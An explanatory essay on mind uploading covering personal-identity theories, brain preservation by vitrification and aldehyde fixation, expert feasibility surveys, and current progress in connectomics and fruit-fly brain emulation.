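# Mind uploading, brain preservation and copying: survival or extinction?

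## What is mind uploading, and what would it take to survive it?

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer or other artificial hardware. Nobody has done it. Writers on the subject call the mind or person that would result an upload. Many of them are drawn to uploading as a possible way to survive the death of the body, since software can run for as long as somebody maintains a machine to run it on. Philosophers disagree about whether the original person would survive as the upload.

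Most technical writers on mind uploading have whole brain emulation in mind. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the brain did. The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces its inner causal workings, down to some chosen level of detail. For a brain, that level could be the firing of whole neurons, the electrical state of their membranes, or the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The builders would need a complete inventory of the parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but they would not need to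 know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, finer detail makes no functional difference, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Zanichelli and colleagues use "whole brain" only for models with at least 90 per cent of the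 original's neurons, and in mice and humans they find nothing beyond proofs of concept.

### Four ways to do it

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts the possible procedures by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, or gradual replacement, tiny machines would each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it, until no biological neurons remained. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner not yet invented would record a living brain, without harming it, in enough detail to build the model. In reconstructive uploading, the builders would work from whatever records a person had left, such as medical scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and the testimony of people who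 knew them.

Destructive and nondestructive uploading are both forms of scan-and-copy uploading, because each produces a record first and an emulation afterwards. The emulation may come long after the record, and a brain in cold storage could wait decades before anyone is able to scan it. This matters in practice because, as Chalmers points out, anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can arrange for such storage now and leave instructions for what to do with the brain.

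Destructive uploading will probably come first, although Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest method for the person undergoing it. Sandberg and Bostrom saw poor prospects for nondestructive scanning. They thought magnetic resonance imaging was the only noninvasive technique that might work even in principle, and in living tissue the drift of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, far too coarse to show a synapse (the junction at which one neuron signals to another). They expected gradual replacement to be even harder to engineer, because the machinery would have to read a living, changing brain and stand in for its parts at the same time. Anyone who had that machinery could more simply use it to take a brain apart and scan it.

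### Two conditions for survival

Chalmers writes that, from a self-interested point of view, the key question about any of these procedures is "will I survive?" He divides it into whether the upload would be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it, and whether it would be the same person as the original.

Failure on either count would defeat the purpose. If consciousness depends on biology, as some theorists think, an upload might talk and plan exactly as you do without experiencing anything, and it is hard to see how you could have survived as that. But consciousness alone would not be enough. In a commentary on Chalmers for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), John Danaher points out that other people are conscious too, and their consciousness does not have the value for you that your own has. A conscious upload might be another person rather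 than you.

Researchers could meet every measurable target in the field and still not know whether an emulation was conscious or whether their first human subject had survived. Sandberg and Bostrom rank success criteria for emulation, and one of the higher levels is an emulation whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Above that level, they separately list an emulation with the same kind of subjective experiences as the original and one that counts as a continuation of the original person. They decline to examine either because they consider both poorly understood and hard to test. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey.

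### Being exactly alike and being one and the same

Much of the difficulty about the "same person" comes from an ambiguity in the word "same". Two new coins from one mint may look exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself. The coin in your hand is numerically identical to the coin that was in your pocket a minute ago, and to no other coin, however similar.

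Either relation can hold without the other. If you point to a child in an old class photograph and say "that's me", you are claiming numerical identity with someone who hardly resembles you. When friends say that someone is "not the same person" after an illness, they mean that her character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry points out that this remark presupposes that she still exists and has changed. The question about uploading concerns numerical identity, that is, whether you would still exist at all.

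An example from Chalmers shows that likeness cannot settle whether an upload would be you. Imagine a twin who duplicates your brain and body molecule for molecule. The twin thinks as you do and, on Chalmers's view of consciousness, has experiences exactly like yours. You would survive if someone killed only the twin, but you would die if someone killed only you, though the twin's survival might be some comfort to you beforehand. An exact match of organisation therefore does not make two beings one person, and a perfect emulation could match your organisation and still be somebody else.

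The example is a weaker objection to uploading than it may seem. Your imaginary twin matches you only by coincidence or accident of birth, but an upload would have its memories because you had them first and a scanner copied them. Optimists and pessimists, in Chalmers's terms, disagree about whether that causal link is enough for survival. An optimist holds that a person can survive uploading, and a pessimist holds that the upload is someone else or no one. Pessimists also argue more directly from the possibility that the copy and the original exist side by side, but the dispute depends on what it takes for a person to persist through time, and there are several established views about that.

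### What makes a later person you?

Modern discussion goes back to John Locke, who in the late seventeenth century defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Many readers have taken from him a memory criterion, on which a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had. It is uncertain whether Locke held this view, and it fails in that simple form. Suppose a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. This is impossible, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

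Defenders of psychological views repair the criterion by counting beliefs, intentions and character along with memory. They require only overlapping chains in which later mental states depend causally on earlier ones, so the old woman is linked to the student through the lawyer. On such a view, an upload could be you if it has a mind and if copying is the right sort of causal dependence. Psychological theorists disagree about whether copying qualifies. A related case is a machine that transfers the whole contents of one brain into another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sydney Shoemaker accepts that the person would move with those contents, while Peter Unger denies it.

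On a biological view, you are a living organism, or at least a living brain, and you last as long as it does. Your survival doesn't depend on memory, since you were once a foetus with no mental life and could go on existing in a permanent vegetative state. Uploading doesn't move a living organism or brain into a computer, so people who hold this view tend to be pessimistic about surviving it. Those who identify you with the whole organism must also accept that a surgeon who moved your brain into another head would leave you behind without a brain, which most people find hard to believe.

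On the further-fact view, a complete account of brains, bodies, and mental and physical events could still leave out whether the later person is you. According to the PhilArchive paper *Personal Identity*, nearly all current theorists reject souls and other separately existing selves, but one can reject them and still hold that identity involves a fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. The view leaves open whether you would survive uploading, since no inspection of the scan or the software would be guaranteed to reveal whether the further fact obtained.

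No view has majority support. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned toward a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The remaining 37 per cent were unsure, did not know the issue well enough, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave another answer. Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, doubt that numerical identity is what we should care about when we hope to survive. On their view, an upload that was not strictly you might still give you most of what you wanted from survival.

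### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of mind uploading to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts, with no break in consciousness. Fiction writers soon took up related ideas. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* entry, Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore published a story in 1943 in which a suicidal man's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer, and in 1963 Cordwainer Smith put several human personalities into a computer built around a mouse's brain. Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) describes a city whose central computer stores citizens' minds when they die and later downloads them into new bodies.

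Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave mind uploading its first popular technical treatment in *Mind Children* (1988), which described replacing a conscious brain with software, neuron by neuron. A year later Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on how one might map a human brain with electron microscopes and image-analysis software, and predicted that a complete analysis of its connections was "only a few decades away". In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute brought neuroscientists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists to Oxford for a two-day workshop, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The participants discussed only feasibility and left questions of identity and ethics for another occasion.

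### The same question about a species

Bernal was writing about humanity as a whole, and he thought the process might end with humanity losing its bodies altogether. That raises the question of survival on a larger scale. Suppose everyone alive uploads and no bodies remain. The minds on computers remember human childhoods, speak human languages and regard themselves as the people who uploaded. Has humanity continued, or has it ended and left copies behind?

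Whether individual people survive uploading does not settle whether the human species does. Even if everyone survives, as optimists expect, *Homo sapiens* might still be extinct, because a biological species seems to need living members. If pessimists are right that every original person dies, the uploads might still carry on the human line, in something like the way children carry on a family after their parents die. Moravec's title suggests this second picture. How far we can trust it depends on what we mean by the extinction of humanity and which aspects of humanity we want to continue.

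## Can a brain be preserved well enough to keep the person?

Nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it. A person dying now can hope for uploading only if someone stores their brain until the technology arrives and the stored brain still holds what made them who they were.

### What has to be saved

For an upload, preservation has to save whatever in the brain holds long-term memories and character. Evidence suggests that these don't depend on continuous electrical activity, which no storage method could maintain. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that patients come through this with little effect on long-term memory or personality, as have some avalanche survivors after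 long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memory probably depends on temporary states of the cells, so the last moments before preservation may be lost whatever the method.

Long-term memories must therefore have some stable physical form, which neuroscientists call an engram. Since 2012 researchers have been able to tag the neurons active while a mouse learns something, then make the mouse recall it by stimulating those neurons with light. The leading candidate for the engram is the pattern of connections between neurons, together with the strength of each synapse. But *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists several others, including changes in the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, chemical modifications inside the cell, and changes to the insulation around nerve fibres.

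They also describe how cold affects dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. On mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. Since people keep their memories through deep cooling, the visible spines are unlikely to be the only record of those memories. Something less visible presumably determines where spines regrow, and a preservation method would have to save that too.

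### Information-theoretic death

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Its defenders think the law declares death too early. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* describes two legal definitions of death: the halting of circulation and breathing, or the irreversible loss of all brain function. In practice, whether a loss counts as irreversible depends on what doctors can do about it, which changes over time.

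Ralph Merkle, who wrote the 1989 report on mapping a human brain, proposed a criterion for death that does not depend on current medicine. His *Information-Theoretic Death* defines a person as dead when "the structures that encode memory and personality have been so disrupted" that nobody could recover them even in principle. Cremation meets this test. Merkle compares the body to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working at once, but with enough effort somebody could still recover the data on its disk. Legal death can come much earlier. If a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, doctors can declare death when they could still have restarted the heart. A court can even declare a sailor dead who is alive but stranded on an island.

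Brain cells survive for a time after death is declared. Vrselja (2019) describes an experiment in which pumping a blood substitute through pig brains up to four hours after death restored circulation, metabolism and some spontaneous synaptic activity. This was far from revival, because the brains showed no overall electrical activity of the kind that accompanies consciousness.

Nobody can apply Merkle's criterion to a borderline case without knowing the limits of all possible technology. Merkle also assumes that a person has not died if someone could restore their memory and personality, whereas a pessimist about uploading would say that the restored mind might be somebody else. His criterion is more useful as a necessary condition for uploading. If the information is gone, no later scan can recover it, but its survival would not settle the dispute about identity.

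### Cooling without ice

Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes a procedure that has changed little since the early 1970s at Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. When a member dies, people at the bedside cool the body, inject a blood thinner and perform chest compressions to keep blood moving. Alcor's team then connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to near freezing and replaces the blood with a clear solution so that clots do not block the vessels. Next the team pumps in a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. If enough of it reaches the tissue, the fluid in and around the cells thickens as it cools and sets as a glass instead of forming ice crystals, a process called vitrification. The body is then stored in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), Merkle wrote that there is little dispute that a person stored at that temperature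 is stable; the damage happens before the body reaches it.

Ice is the older problem. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reports that, under the microscope, slices that had been frozen and thawed showed severe damage, while vitrified slices showed generally good to excellent structure. A slice can absorb cryoprotectant from all sides, but a whole brain has to receive it through its blood vessels. Water leaves the brain through the vessel walls faster than cryoprotectant enters, so the brain dries out and can lose half its weight or more. Cryonicists treat this shrinkage as a sign that the perfusion went well.

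In 2026 Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine released a preprint with the most detailed study so far of the shrinkage's effects. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a review by a researcher who has proposed the rival method of chemical fixation, describes the results. Fahy's team perfused rabbit brains with a cryoprotectant called M22 for an hour, then vitrified and rewarmed them. Synapses were visible under the electron microscope, but the tissue was too compressed for the reviewer to follow individual nerve fibres. When the team partly washed out the cryoprotectant before fixing the tissue for microscopy, neurons looked more normal, though some areas were still hard to interpret. Washing out more of it made some neurons burst. The team says it has solved this problem but has not yet published the data.

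The same preprint includes samples from one human brain. The donor, a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer, had been short of oxygen for two days before legal death, and perfusion began three hours after it. These conditions are more realistic for cryonics, since most people who sign up will not die in a laboratory. Cells in the partly rehydrated samples had recovered their general shapes, but the team examined them only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections between cells were intact.

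Other researchers judge vitrification by whether the tissue works again afterwards. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, a 2026 paper on mice, reports success with slices of brain tissue but much more difficulty with whole brains. When the researchers loaded the cryoprotectant gradually, brains shrank to about 45 per cent of normal mass and showed no synaptic response. Alternating the cryoprotectant with a weaker solution allowed them to vitrify a brain at its normal size, but the brain swelled when the cryoprotectant was washed out, so they settled on a protocol that tolerates some shrinkage.

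### Fixing first, then cooling

Neuroscientists have long preserved brain tissue for study with aldehydes such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which bind proteins together and stop decay almost at once. Tissue fixed this way can keep its shape for decades in fluid, although Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that some of its molecules gradually become harder to detect. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines fixation with cold. Robert McIntyre and Fahy published the method in 2015 after trying it on rabbits and pigs. They pumped a glutaraldehyde solution through the brain's blood vessels, then added the cryoprotectant ethylene glycol (the main ingredient of car antifreeze) in rising concentrations over several hours, up to 65 per cent, and finally vitrified the brain at −135 °C. Because the fixative already held the tissue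 in place, they could add the cryoprotectant slowly. Even very slow loading did not by itself stop the brain from shrinking, though, and the hardest part of developing the method was getting the cryoprotectant through the vessel walls.

The method won both prizes offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started in 2010. The large-mammal prize, awarded in 2018 for a pig brain, was worth US$80,000, according to Gizmodo. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* states that entrants had to preserve the connectome of a whole brain in a way that would very probably last at least 100 years. The connectome had to be traceable, meaning that a person looking at the images could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

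McIntyre's new company, Nectome, describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched the preservation of a rabbit and a pig over three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged them himself with an electron microscope that shaves a block of tissue layer by layer and photographs each new surface. The images had a resolution of 8 or 16 nanometres, and a typical synapse is about 100 nanometres wide. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who works on connectomes, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the entry had won. They could not image a whole brain, so Hayworth took samples at random from different regions. These samples are good evidence about the brain in general, but they cannot rule out that the method failed in a small region. The foundation published the images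 for others to check.

The bonds that hold a fixed brain's proteins in place also stop the proteins working, and nobody knows how to undo those bonds throughout a brain. Eric Drexler, who discussed combining fixation with cold storage in *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, hoped that molecular machines might one day repair such tissue. Without something of that kind, the brain will never run again. The practical use of a fixed brain is as a record from which somebody might build an emulation or, as Nectome's chief scientist Borys Wróbel has suggested, a physical reconstruction.

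The choice of method therefore depends partly on what you think a person is. An optimist about uploading has good reason to prefer fixation, because it preserves the brain's structure better. Someone who holds a biological view has more reason to prefer vitrification, because it leaves a remote possibility that someone could thaw and repair the original brain.

### The minutes after death

The 2015 procedure started with a living, anaesthetised animal, so there was no delay. It is not available to people. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of no country where a team could legally start preserving a patient before the heart stops, even when the patient has asked for it and has already taken lethal medication under an assisted-dying law.

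After the heart stops, it becomes harder to get preservative into the brain. Clots and other debris block the small vessels, surrounding cells swell and press on them, muscle-like cells in the vessel walls contract, and eventually the walls break down. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a preprint review, identifies these changes as a major barrier to delivering preservatives evenly. Some regions may receive no preservative and continue to decay, even when others receive plenty.

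Nectome at first thought that it might have two hours after death to begin perfusion, but that estimate proved too long. It began perfusing the body of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after he died. He had motor neurone disease, had chosen an assisted death and had donated his body to research. Nectome calls the result the best-preserved whole human brain it has seen, but some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that even a well-perfused region was not traceable. Every other human brain that the company had preserved after an appreciable delay fell short in the same way.

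Nectome then returned to animal research. Its 2026 preprint on pigs, whose abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, puts the limit between cardiac arrest and the start of blood washout at about 14 minutes, and the company works to a limit of 12. Within that window, its researchers report traceable whole brains, based on light and electron microscopy. They also propose cheaper storage without vitrification and expect the structure to last for thousands of years, though this is a projection from chemistry.

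Nectome also invited an outsider, Andrew Critch, to watch a preservation. Critch co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants. The team gave a rat a blood thinner, simulated an assisted death and waited five minutes after its heart stopped before starting the nine-hour procedure. They then kept one half of the brain at −32 °C overnight and the other half in an oven at 60 °C, to imitate at least a week at room temperature. Critch chose slices with a random number generator and took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that both halves were traceable and almost equally well preserved, and he recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

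This is weaker evidence than the 2018 prize. The pig preprint has not passed peer review. The outside check covered only one rat, and Critch had agreed beforehand to back Nectome's application if he liked what he saw. But unlike the prize, this evidence concerns the situation a dying person would face.

Nectome now intends to offer the procedure to terminally ill people who use Oregon's assisted-dying law. They would take the medication themselves, and the team would start as soon as they were declared legally dead. Customers would therefore have to schedule their deaths. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), ethicists worry that a commercial service could strain the purpose of the law and make consent harder to judge. The procedure would do little for someone who dies suddenly, or of dementia that has already destroyed much of the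 brain.

### What neuroscientists and physicians think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have run two surveys on whether preservation could work. The first, in 2024, went to researchers who had published on engrams and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. It received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. The second, in October 2025, surveyed 334 US physicians on an online platform, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a median estimate of 25.5 per cent. This estimate depends on assumptions the physicians were asked to make, so it is not the overall chance of being revived. The table lists each group's assumptions.

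| Respondents | What they had to suppose | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Successful aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation of an animal's brain | Chance that it keeps enough information, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | A structural map of one animal's brain, with activity recordings only from others of its species | Chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce its long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
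| Neuroscientists | A structural map, with recordings from the same animal's brain cells | The same | 62% |
| US physicians | A patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with tests showing the brain intact down to the synapses | Chance that it keeps a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival may be possible even in the distant future | 25.5% |

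Every question assumes that preservation has gone well. The physicians did not estimate how often it would, or whether anyone would later develop a way to revive the patient and choose to use it. The chance of reviving a real customer, which also depends on these things, must be lower than their answer about retained information. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5 per cent with the 22 per cent of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison is still misleading because it sets a guess about one condition for survival beside an observed survival rate. Asked more simply about revival, 47 per cent of the physicians found it implausible and 27.9 per cent plausible.

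The neuroscientists' answers on decoding memories clustered around 10 per cent and around 75 per cent, so relatively few people held a view close to the median. The medians for recovering some memories and for emulating the animal's memory as a whole are almost the same, which is odd because the second must be much harder. Perhaps most respondents treated both as the question of whether structure is enough. Engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group for decoding memories, 30 against 50 per cent, but there were few of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

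Only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group responded. Their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation were less likely to select themselves. The physicians, however, could see from the title that the survey was about preservation after death. The investigators are not neutral either, since Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. The answers still show that the idea is not confined to a fringe, but the figures of 25 and 40 per cent are opinions about something no one has tested, not measured success rates.

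The neuroscientists' median estimate was that human brain emulation had an even chance of being achieved by around 2125, so the century of storage the prize requires may be barely enough.

### Does intact structure mean readable memories?

Sceptics can accept all the microscopy and still doubt that a preserved brain contains a recoverable person. Hayworth and Seung tested whether they could trace connections, not whether anyone could find out from the tissue what the pig had learned. Fixation stops all activity and lets the chemical and electrical gradients across cell membranes run down. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists what else might be needed to read memories besides a static snapshot, 46.5 per cent chose measurements of changing neural activity. Although 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, they did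 not agree on which features of a synapse carry the information. Nobody has found an equivalent for memory of the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

Defenders of preservation reply that nobody needs to work out how the brain encodes memories, because a faithful emulation would remember on its own. On this view, a preserved brain is like a computer's hard drive with the power off, and its activity can be restarted if the structure is complete, as happens in patients after circulatory arrest.

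I think the reply works against the claim that memories vanish when activity stops, but it doesn't show that a fixed brain is enough.

When a surgical patient's brain restarts, its own molecules are still in place, but the builders of an emulation would have only the details that the fixative preserved and the scanner could resolve. They would have to infer the rest from other brains.

Experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* have the same limitation, because they tested living animals and not emulations built from a scan. Worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers vitrified and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the original experimenters co-wrote, notes that no independent group has replicated the result and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

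A preserved brain might have lost molecular detail that its memories depended on, even if all its connections can be traced. If today's microscopes can't trace the connections, a better instrument might still find enough information to reconstruct them. A more direct test would be to train an animal, preserve its brain, and ask people who don't know what it learned to work it out from the tissue or an emulation. That would require far more complete maps and models of mammalian brains than anyone has yet built.

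## How much of a brain can be copied into a computer today?

The largest brain with a finished connectome belongs to a fruit fly, and nobody has yet built a computer model that does everything a fly's brain does. To emulate a brain, researchers have to image the tissue, trace the neurons through the images, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the model and connect it to a body. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have made much more progress in mapping brains than in finding out what the mapped cells do.

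### Imaging and tracing

To see individual synapses, researchers cut a chemically fixed brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the outline of each neuron from one section to the next. It makes mistakes, so people have to check and correct the tracing, a step called proofreading.

The first connectome, published in 1986, was that of the worm *C. elegans*. The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain was not published until 2024, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). It covers the brain of one female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Fly laboratories, central teams and volunteers spent about 33 person-years proofreading it. When the team proofread 826 neurons a second time, very little changed.

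Even this map has gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the team could attach only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends to a proofread neuron, mostly because the rest are on fine twigs that nobody had yet joined to a larger branch. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell, because the images were too coarse to show them. These gaps could matter more for copying one particular fly than for studying how flies work in general, since the strong connections are largely the same from fly to fly.

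In mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain. Software detected 523 million synapses in it, four times as many as in the fly. Proofreaders have so far corrected only a small fraction of the mapped neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, they have fully corrected 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. The table compares these maps with the best recordings of living brains, mostly using figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

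| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Small areas, in patients |

The gap between mapping brains and recording their activity will probably widen. A laboratory can spend years mapping preserved tissue, but researchers must record activity while the animal is alive. The methods that cover the most neurons detect calcium entering active cells, but they usually take only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch every signal. Electrodes are fast enough but record only a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely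 difficult for the foreseeable future, so anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer most of its behaviour from its structure.

### Why a wiring diagram does not fix a brain's activity

Two brains with the same wiring diagram, or connectome, could behave differently. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, which is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. The strength also depends on the receptors at each synapse, and electron microscopy reveals little about them. Nor does it directly show which chemical a neuron releases. For the fly, software predicts the chemical from the appearance of the synapses, and a wrong prediction can make a neuron that excites others inhibit them in a simulation.

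Neurons also differ in their ion channels, which affect how readily they fire. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, can act well beyond a single synapse. For example, a hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Researchers know of hundreds of neuromodulators but have sensors for only a few.

Synapses also keep changing with experience. A scan could at best capture their strengths at one moment, so an upload would still need rules for changing them. Without those rules, it might remember its past but be unable to form new long-term memories.

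Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural wiring for four decades, and their simulations reproduce some of its basic movements. But in experiments on living worms, the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spreads, partly because neurons also signal to one another outside synapses.

How activity spreads through the fly's brain is similarly uncertain. Analyses that count paths through its connectome find short routes between almost any two neurons, so activity might spread easily across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) instead models how activity would change over time in the same wiring, and in that model small groups of neurons work almost independently. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies and measure what happens elsewhere in the brain.

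Zanichelli and colleagues propose thoroughly mapping and recording the brains of worms, flies and young zebrafish, because both can be done in the same animal. Researchers would learn the rules by which structure determines activity, then apply them to mammals. The plan is sensible, but it depends on those rules holding in larger brains. The rules would also have to be precise enough to recover one individual's synapses, whereas averages for each cell type might be much easier to find.

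### Running the fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring could do with almost nothing added. They modelled 127,400 neurons and treated them all as identical apart from their connections and the chemical each releases. The voltage v of each neuron follows the equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

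where v_rest is a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each firing raises g in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses, or lowers it if the first neuron is inhibitory. The team took the electrical constants from earlier work on flies. They left only one number free, the effect of a single synapse, set it at 0.275 millivolts and used it throughout the brain.

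When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a computer model of a fly's brain, activity reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run. When they shuffled the model's connection strengths, this happened in only 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the real connection strengths.

The team also tested the model against living flies, switching chosen neurons on or off with light or recording their activity. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, but without the largest test the figure was 84 per cent. That test covered 106 types of neuron, and only 14 made real flies extend the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" every time would therefore have been right for about 87 per cent of the types tested. The model was right for about 95 per cent, and 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so.

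The model's mistakes had understandable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The inhibitory cell type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly by suppressing another inhibitory neuron, but it did nothing in the model. A second type, Usnea, appears to depend on a neuropeptide, one of the chemical signals the model leaves out.

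These results concern short neural pathways from a taste or touch to a movement. They are good evidence that wiring carries much of the information behind such reflexes, but the model did not simulate hunger and could not learn.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They built a network of 64 cell types with connections taken from the connectome, then filled in missing properties by training the network to perform a visual task. Its activity matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments. But the Carboncopies Foundation points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the network is built from a circuit template based on many samples, so it does not describe how any specific fly's brain works. The foundation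 promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to play down progress.

### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive wrote on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and The Decoder reported the company's announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

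The technical account that Eon Systems itself published, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined the two published brain models to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The team set by hand how strongly those neurons affect speed or turning. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, is Eon's head of engineering.

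The brain model selected an action, such as walking, turning or grooming, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies moved the individual legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, turn such commands into movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article in the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that Eon simulated none of these neurons. It argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Activity from the visual model had little influence on the fly's behaviour, and Eon itself calls it somewhat "decorative".

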